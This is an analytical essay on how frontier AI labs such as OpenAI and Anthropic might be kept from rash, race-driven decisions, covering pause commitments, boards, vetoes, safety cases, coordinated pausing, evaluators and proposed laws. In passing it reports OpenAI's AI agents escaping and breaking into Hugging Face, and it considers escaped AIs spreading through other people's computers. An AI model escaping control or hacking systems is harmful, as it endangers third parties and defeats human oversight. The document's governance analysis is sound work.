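AI companies have strong financial reasons not to pause. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It has also promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, so it must pay for most of it even if it stops training. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

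Investors can punish AI companies for talking about restraint. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks this kind of reaction gives Anthropic and OpenAI a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely believe they should. He adds that neither wants to go first without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Altman nevertheless said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, which is a real cost if he follows through.

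But a delay does not always lower a company's share price. On the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%. Some of that rise probably had nothing to do with his essay, because a major share index added the company that day and index funds had to buy its shares. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and its recent products stayed on sale throughout.

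Some of the restraint directly protects the business. Better security serves Anthropic's shareholders as well as the public, because it makes it harder for a thief to copy model weights that the company spent heavily to develop. Critics suspect that the leading companies talk about danger to win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is happening in front of a wary public.

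These pauses reduce risk even if they are also profitable, but the companies' motives matter for predicting what they will do next. A lab that waits because it loses little by waiting may stop doing so when a competitor is about to overtake it, and no company is known to have lost first place because of a training pause in 2026.

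## Which arrangements inside a lab could stop a rash decision?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 because their leaders chose to. Safeguards matter most when leaders would choose otherwise, and sincere leaders are the hardest to restrain. An executive who cuts corners for money usually knows it and fears exposure, but one who believes that a reckless rival will be ready next month will think that whoever wrote the rules never imagined this emergency, and may convince the people who are supposed to enforce the rules. In Critch's scenario, a safeguard is of little use unless it still works when an executive believes that a rival is about to be ready.

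### Promises made in advance

A lab can promise to stop at a certain point while that point still seems far away. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards are not good enough.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards, whatever competitors were doing. A footnote made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global disaster was imminent. Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Leaders in Critch's scenario might well think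 they were in such an emergency, but this policy would at least have required them to tell somebody outside the lab.

The October 2024 version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This would cover a careless rival who will be ready next month. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

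In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and regular risk reports. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Leaders who feel pressure to rush because they believe a rival is only a month behind can therefore conclude that the promise does not apply to them.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. Critics answer that a promise to pause is only useful if the developer keeps it even when pausing would hurt it. Tech Trenches similarly complained that a separate Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept".

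Both sides have a point. An unconditional promise gives outsiders false comfort if leaders would break it anyway. Anthropic also delayed its next training run in November 2026 even though no rival had agreed to do the same. But employees who want to object can cite a written promise, and Anthropic's employees had less to cite after February 2026.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a narrower exception. If another developer has produced or released a system at one of the framework's two top levels of danger, "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that danger. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

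Taken literally, this exception does better on the test than Anthropic's, because a rival who will be ready next month has not yet done anything to trigger it. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once someone else's dangerous system is available without any. But a lab with no rules could start a race to the bottom, in which labs that follow the clause lower their safeguards to just above its level. Two labs that both followed the clause could not start one between themselves, since each would have to stay more careful than the other. There is also no agreed scale for comparing one company's safeguards with another's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change in the same version, saying that OpenAI had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and left this off its list of changes.

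OpenAI's leaders also make management's final decisions on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

The law makes some of these promises binding. Since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements, and keeps a separate *Preparedness Framework* for practices that may go further. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, and thezvi complains that it wrote one for the law and the other "for real". The legally enforceable promises may therefore be the less demanding ones.

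A company can also revise its legal framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab could therefore apparently change a rule and act on the change before publishing either.

### Boards and trusts

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had clear legal authority because their nonprofit board controlled the company and investors could not outvote it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered to hire them. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

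A law firm's review later found that the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the dismissal showed that a board with the power to remove a leader can still be unable to use it if the staff and the money will follow the leader elsewhere. OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a pending share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees who believed that the board was letting a reckless rival take the lead would have an even stronger reason to revolt.

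OpenAI has since given its board a less drastic power, the authority to delay launches. It set up a safety committee in 2024, as PBS reported in *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training*. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead its work on the risks of highly capable AI, had just resigned and complained that safety was taking "a backseat to shiny products". Altman was originally a member of the committee, which is chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. That September it became independent of management and gained this authority, as Peters reported in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*.

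When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further commitments. The committee can now require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain argues in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that the commitments also cover the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing.

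Staff are much less likely to revolt over a delayed launch than over the loss of their chief executive, so this committee has a better chance of succeeding than the 2023 board had. But company leaders brief the committee, and they will describe an emergency if they sincerely believe there is one. Its clearest power is also over releases, and a team could use an AI against competitors without releasing it. The committee's record is hard to judge, because when Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, he would not say whether it ever had.

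Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who hold no shares in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. The board must consult the trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the trust cannot directly block a change or a launch. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

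The trust has appointed directors, but nobody has reported that it stopped a decision, and it was in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a company. It might determine what kind of people are in charge in the critical month, but it would do little to restrain them then.

### NASA's separate engineers

NASA had to address a similar conflict between schedule and safety after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Engineers tried to get photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. Investigators found that NASA had been under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline.

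The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A shuttle manager who wanted a waiver would then have to ask someone whose career did not depend on the launch date.

NASA adopted a version of this, and it was soon tested. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might come off the tank again. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, and the flight went well. He had argued partly that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two men did not take their objection further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

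Independent engineers made sure that the man in charge heard the objection, but they could not make him accept it. They were willing to give way partly because the crew had a refuge, which the world would not have if a lab made an irreversible mistake with AGI.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 it merged safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The memo announcing the merger said that model training had become much faster and release cycles much shorter. The merger may help safety researchers influence a model early, when it is easiest to change, but it also means their boss answers to the person responsible for research progress.

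### Two keys

The United States' two-person rule forbids anyone to work with a nuclear weapon unless a second person is present who knows the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally needs a second crew to do the same.

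These rules protect against a rogue officer, but not against a rash president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. The crews check that an order is authentic, but do not judge whether it is wise. The air force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked, while training for missile duty in 1973, how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

Requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights makes theft harder, but if both report to the same chief executive, they will probably both obey a rash order. President Truman's decision to leave atomic bombs with a civilian agency was a stronger check, because a general who wanted to use one needed another institution to hand it over. A lab could do something similar by giving an outside body one of the keys needed to run its most dangerous models.

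Guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 let any one of several senior reviewers veto a reinforcement learning run on its best models. The reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

Requiring several reviewers to approve a training run helps more when they judge it independently. If each of three reviewers had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would approve it 0.8% of the time. If they had all accepted the same account of what a rival was about to do, they could all approve it close to 20% of the time. The guidelines apply to training, and a veto over training would not stop a team from misusing a model it had already finished.

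### Staff who object

To make dissent part of somebody's job, the same guidelines require a member of another team to look for flaws in the safety argument, estimate the risk independently, and report on both before a run goes ahead. The training team has to respond. A person who criticises a plan because the rules require it is less likely to seem disloyal than someone who volunteers the criticism. But the report is only advice, and the reviewers who receive it may already have made up their minds.

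Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's leaders had not followed such advice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's AI agents escaped. Executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. This makes haste a more likely cause of the Hugging Face break-in than the companies' own accounts suggested, but it does not show that following the employees' advice would have prevented the break-in.

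Then, in early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the break-in. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's secrets.

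OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It also said it never dismisses people for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI has since signed up METR and three other organisations as outside evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Even if the dismissals were fair, other employees may conclude, as the three warned, that talking to outsiders is dangerous.

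California's SB 53 would protect only some conversations of this kind. It bars large developers from punishing employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, but only if those employees work on the most serious safety risks. A catastrophic risk is defined as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and regularly update their directors on what comes through it.

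That list does not include conversations with METR or a journalist. It also excludes staff whose work has nothing to do with safety risks, though other employment laws may help them. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationally.

Whistleblower law makes it safer for an employee to alert someone who might stop a rash decision, but it doesn't let the employee stop it. In a crisis that lasts a month, the person alerted would have to understand the warning, believe it and get a court or government to act within weeks. California sued OpenAI over its safety culture, but only months after the Hugging Face break-in. An employee who expects a lawsuit to take years may also doubt that legal protection would help much. Rotblat, who left Los Alamos without being able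 to say why, would have had more options under such a law, but he would still have needed someone outside the project with the power to intervene.

### Waiting before using a new model

A fixed delay applies even if nobody has convinced the lab that there is a danger. Anthropic began an experiment with one in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, and would let a government agency extend the wait. He compares the delay to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor,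 UA.News reports.

A 90-day wait looks much more useful than a 14-day one. If some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities really took two months of testing to find, a 14-day wait would have ended well before they were found, while a 90-day wait would have left a month to spare.

The shorter wait would still set back a lab that expects a rival next month, since it would use up almost half of the time available. But Anthropic imposed the rule on itself and can lift it. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as making models more capable. The two overlap, because a better method for finding errors in an AI's reasoning can make the AI both safer and more capable.

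The rule also covers only one use of a new model, building better AI, which Amodei designed it to slow. It would not stop a team from using the model against a competitor's computers on the first day, especially if the team believed this was security work.

### Making the lab prove its case

If nobody can show that an action is either safe or dangerous, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A safety case puts that burden on the people who want to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

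OpenAI accepted in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before a lab continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI will require stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training, and it expects this to slow its releases. It has also cut its training environments off from the live internet, and it puts several barriers around models so that it does not rely on any single barrier.

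No run can start or continue without a safety case, so nobody has to invoke the requirement. Under the September guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time. If a new security flaw undermines a safety case, OpenAI must begin pausing every run that depends on it. Automatic pauses should work better than most safeguards against leaders who sincerely want to hurry, because nobody needs the courage to stop the run, and the leaders would have to order a restart on the record.

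The written argument is easier to corrupt. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI lab's staff could make a similar mistake if they had only three weeks to write a safety case and everyone knew which conclusion the leadership needed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that has to be defensible, and that requires a reader who is free to attack it. OpenAI's guidelines provide for a critic from another team and give auditors and the board's safety committee access to the documents, but the company's executives still decide whether a run goes ahead.

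On 30 November OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor what a model does (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The proposal does not cover what would happen to a company that went ahead without showing this.

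### Two standards for the whole project

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years working on alignment, has written eight principles for people in an AGI race. He was at the company when it drafted its *Preparedness Framework*, and he recalls that the first draft did not rule out releasing a model at the Critical risk level. A senior executive, he says, asked staff whether they couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. He credits the company for this, but he was still uncomfortable that the chief executive would make the decision.

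Two of his principles are about authority. A lab should seek the broadest and most legitimate approval it can get for a risky decision, and nobody should give power to unaccountable people or structures. Four concern the race itself. A lab should have a way out of it, keep accurate intelligence about rivals, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be, and seriously try the alternatives. Another is that people should notice when they can no longer keep to their principles.

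A team following the principles about intelligence and a rival's victory would check two estimates in the waiting calculation, the chance that rivals will stop it (*h*) and humanity's prospects if they do (*b*). These checks matter because a team can carry on after its rival is out of the race, as the Manhattan Project did with Germany.

His remaining principle is not to impose serious risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He first suggested that the benefit might have to be ten times the harm. A reader objected that this would severely hamper responsible actors, and Saunders proposed a weaker standard of about 95% confidence that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

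Requiring a margin of benefit protects against small errors better than large ones. Suppose a lab may act early only if doing so seems to raise humanity's chance of survival by at least 10 percentage points. In the example with a 10% chance of being stopped and a 20% chance of survival afterwards, acting was better by only 1.3 points, so the lab would have to wait. But if its leaders thought the chance of being stopped was 30%, acting would seem better by 13.5 points and they could go ahead. Sincere fear of a rival produces this kind of large overestimate, so the rule works only if someone other than the frightened leaders estimates the chances.

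Yudkowsky sets out a different standard in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 and published in 2022. He asks for a trustworthy chain of command, the ability to keep research secret, security strong enough to resist foreign spies, and a credible commitment to the common good. He also wants at least one person who understands alignment deeply enough to invent new safety measures and who has either technical control or almost unlimited influence. He says the project also needs enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious competitors.

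Saunders wants outsiders to be able to check the leaders, while Yudkowsky mainly wants trustworthy leaders and a project that does not leak. These aims conflict because keeping more people out of a lab leaves fewer who could notice that its leaders are wrong. Yudkowsky's expert could stop a rash decision, but only if the expert does not share the leaders' fear. His requirement of a year's lead would help more, since a team that really was a year ahead would have no rival about to catch up. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart, which suggests that none of them meets this requirement.

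### When waiting would be the mistake

Any of these arrangements could also block a necessary action. A board might take two weeks to meet while an escaped AI spread, or a reviewer with ties to a competitor might veto a justified response. Bensinger gives the real example of regulators who held up COVID-19 tests.

The strength of the objection depends on how often a drastic act is justified. Suppose 100 teams each propose one, only 5 of the proposals are sound, and each decision-maker is wrong 10% of the time. If one person decides, about 9.5 harmful acts go ahead and 0.5 justified ones are blocked. If four people must all agree, and their mistakes are independent, almost no harmful acts go ahead, but about 1.7 of the 5 justified ones are blocked. Requiring all four to agree is still better unless missing a justified act is more than about eight times as bad as carrying out a harmful one.

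If half of the proposals were sound, four vetoes would block about 17 of the 50 justified acts. The vetoes would then be worthwhile only if a harmful act was more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing a justified one. People who think humanity is doomed without a drastic act will therefore tend to see vetoes as the danger.

Much of this cost comes from applying the same rule to every decision. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes that a risky deployment should need the agreement of four groups, while any one of them could halt things instantly in an emergency. Its author thinks that this would have prevented the launch of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, because the engineers who opposed it could advise but had no veto. One could extend the design to other steps according to how much harm they might do and how easily the lab could reverse them:

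| Step | Who could order it |
|---|---|
| Stop a training run, take a model offline or lock up its weights | Any one of several named people, at once |
| Warn a government, or tell a software maker about a dangerous flaw | Any one of them, who must inform the others |
| Release a defensive tool that the lab can withdraw | Two people who report to different bosses, with a full review within days |
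| Publish a model's weights, attack other people's computers or let an AI copy itself freely | All the groups, including one outside the lab |

OpenAI already has the technical means for the first of these. IT之家 reports that the company's "Control Room" can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. That speed is useful only if someone who disagrees with the leadership is allowed to give the instruction. The COVID-19 tests would have qualified for the third row, since a regulator can withdraw a bad test.

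Leaders in a hurry would be tempted to describe an attack as defence, so the categories must not depend on motives. An engineer can usually tell whether a step affects only the lab's own machines, but whether it is "defensive" is a matter of opinion. The lab should settle the categories before any crisis, and emergency orders should expire after a few days unless the other groups renew them.

The hardest case for these rules is an AI that has escaped from a rival and is spreading through other people's computers. The lab that notices it might be the only one able to stop it, and doing so could mean breaking into thousands of systems without permission. Under these rules the lab could warn the government and the rival immediately, offer its tools, and prepare a response for somebody with legal authority to approve. If nobody answered in time, the lab would have to stand by, which could be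 a terrible mistake. Labs should rehearse the telephone call to make this less likely. But an exception would let the lab's leaders break into those systems on their own judgement, when they were most frightened and had the least time to check whether the threat was real.

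## What could remove the reason to hurry?

Some measures are meant to change what a lab expects from its rivals so that it has less reason to hurry, whereas a veto or a compulsory wait restrains people who still want to hurry. A lab may rush because it believes rivals will overtake it, are less careful, or will attack it or get it shut down. In the waiting calculation, fear of being overtaken or attacked raises *h*, the chance of losing the opportunity during a month of testing. Distrust of rivals' safety work lowers *b*, humanity's chance of survival if the lab loses that opportunity.

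### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

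OpenAI's promise to withdraw mainly addresses the other project's fear of being overtaken. Suppose that, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of the next lab, with enmity at 0.5. If OpenAI withdrew, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.8.

OpenAI has apparently never used the clause, and one can only guess why. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to AGI. The rival must also be ahead, and the leading labs change places every few months. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, both would pass the suggested test, and the clause does not settle which should give way.

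The promise also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's more recent statements, because helping the leader would give it more power, even while ending one contest. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that in November 2026 the company said it wanted many AI companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". Altman had warned in September that one company with an extraordinarily powerful AI might use it to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

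The clause is not a contract. It names no one who could sue to enforce it, and it leaves the terms to later agreements. Someone could argue that OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a legal duty to honour it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on that. A more useful version would name the labs it covers and let an outsider decide when it is triggered. It could also promise a share of the profits to the lab that gives way, since Tan found that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first.

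### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which nobody has to leave the race. Labs test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Once told, the other developers do the same with their own similar models. The first developer isolates the failed model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are reached.

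Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get labs to pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or make a formal agreement with one another to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Or the law could require the tests and the pauses.

The scheme is meant to remove a lab's belief that it will be overtaken if it stops. Take the team that should wait a month only if its chance of being stopped is below about 8%. If it has five rivals, each with an independent 7% chance of stopping it that month, the combined chance is about 30% and the team should act now. If four of the rivals join the agreement and pause, the chance falls to 7%, just low enough for the team to wait. If only three join, the chance is about 13.5% and the team should still act now. An agreement that covers most of the industry may therefore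 fail to change the team's decision.

It also matters who decides that a model has failed. Alaga and Schuett don't specify the danger threshold or which models count as similar. A leading lab would have a reason to test leniently, because a failure would stop its own work and show everyone else what is possible. To counter this, they suggest whistleblower programmes and outside investigators. They also pass on advice that labs should plan for pauses and avoid promising release dates. This advice might have helped OpenAI before its hurried launch of GPT-4o in 2024.

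Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett think an independent auditor who passes on the warnings might avoid some of this problem. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public.

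Both can be right. A lab can let in auditors or publish its safety standards without asking its competitors. Promising competitors that it will delay a product if they delay theirs carries a bigger legal risk, but that promise would do the most to remove the fear of being overtaken.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

An agreement is worth little if nobody can check whether labs are following it, and labs currently know little about one another. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

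Embedded evaluators could provide some of that knowledge. These are independent experts who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as its staff. Amodei wants them to check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and OpenAI promised to match it.

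Evaluators mainly change the belief that rivals are less careful. In Tan's example, a lab that thought its own AGI ten percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's had a saviour premium of 10. If evaluators convince the lab that the gap is two points, the premium falls to 2. But they might instead find that the rival is worse than anyone thought, which would increase the pressure to hurry unless somebody had the power to make the rival stop.

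Evaluators who move between labs should be careful about what they pass on. In the race model, labs that learn how close their rivals are may cut their precautions. So it would be safer to tell a lab that its rival runs proper tests than to tell it that the rival will finish in six weeks.

People with this much access might also notice preparations for an attack on competitors, which would make an attack harder to plan and give rivals less reason to fear one. But they need to see nearly everything, and thezvi writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Unlike bank supervisors, who answer to an authority that can punish the bank, evaluators invited by a lab also depend mostly on the lab's cooperation and on publicity.

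### The staff letter and the White House accord

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to pause. The letter might still weaken the belief that everyone at a rival lab is reckless, since its signatories came from the competing companies.

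President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text.

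The accord could reassure each company that the others are taking some care. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, and no Chinese company signed it.

It also offers little to a lab that fears an attack. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That covers accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but it wouldn't cover an attack in which a lab's leaders ordered an AI to disable a competitor, because the hacking would be intended.

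### What is binding

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The staff letter and the companies' promises about evaluators also have no legal force of their own, though a contract with an evaluator may create some obligations.

The binding rules mostly concern disclosure. A New York law similar to California's SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2027. European law also requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the American government to have the power to block dangerous releases, which went beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress.

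Breaking into a competitor's computers is already a crime, so existing law addresses the fear of attack more directly than the other fears. But that law is weakest against the team Critch described, which thinks it is saving the world and may expect to be too powerful to punish afterwards.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law that would turn several of these promises into duties. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an article in Spanish, summarises the five parts:

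1. Frontier labs would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
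4. The 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model can help build its successors would become law, with an exemption for safety work.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic's proposal in June covered only deployment. The power to block internal use is an important addition because a team could use its AI against competitors without releasing it.

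The compulsory wait addresses the fear of being overtaken, because it applies to every lab. It could also make careful testing cheaper. Suppose a lab takes three months to build each generation of AI with the help of the previous one. A month of extra testing costs it a third of a generation. If a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to six months, the same month costs only a sixth, and a rival can gain less ground in that time. The real difference would be smaller, because labs could keep working with older models during the wait. (Amodei said Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).)

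The effect of this rule depends on how it defines "much more capable". If the phrase meant a 20% improvement on the previous model, a lab could release four models in a row, each 10% better than the last, and improve by 46% in total without ever having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait.

In October 2025, before the new essay appeared, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into passing rules that would protect it from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur, made a similar complaint about the essay in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that the largest labs, which can afford many lawyers, would end up writing the rules, and that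 Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who controlled the AI.

Amodei would exempt small companies, so his proposals don't fit a simple attempt to crush them. Anthropic's June plan applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. But a company that grew past those limits would bear the full cost of complying just as it began to threaten the leaders. Regulatory capture could also affect safety, because leading labs that help to decide what counts as an adequate test may choose one they already pass. thezvi, who supports regulation, worries that labs could easily game the required risk reports.

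Others think the law would do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar answered Amodei by promoting his and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If every lab obeyed, a ban would remove both the reward for building such AI and the pressure to build it before rivals do. But if a lab doubted that its rivals would obey, the ban would make it more afraid of being beaten by one that cheated.

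### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which society could relax as safety methods improve. The proposal also includes a requirement to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

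If every lab has to stop at the same threshold, none can overtake the others by ignoring it. This requires a threshold that everyone can measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

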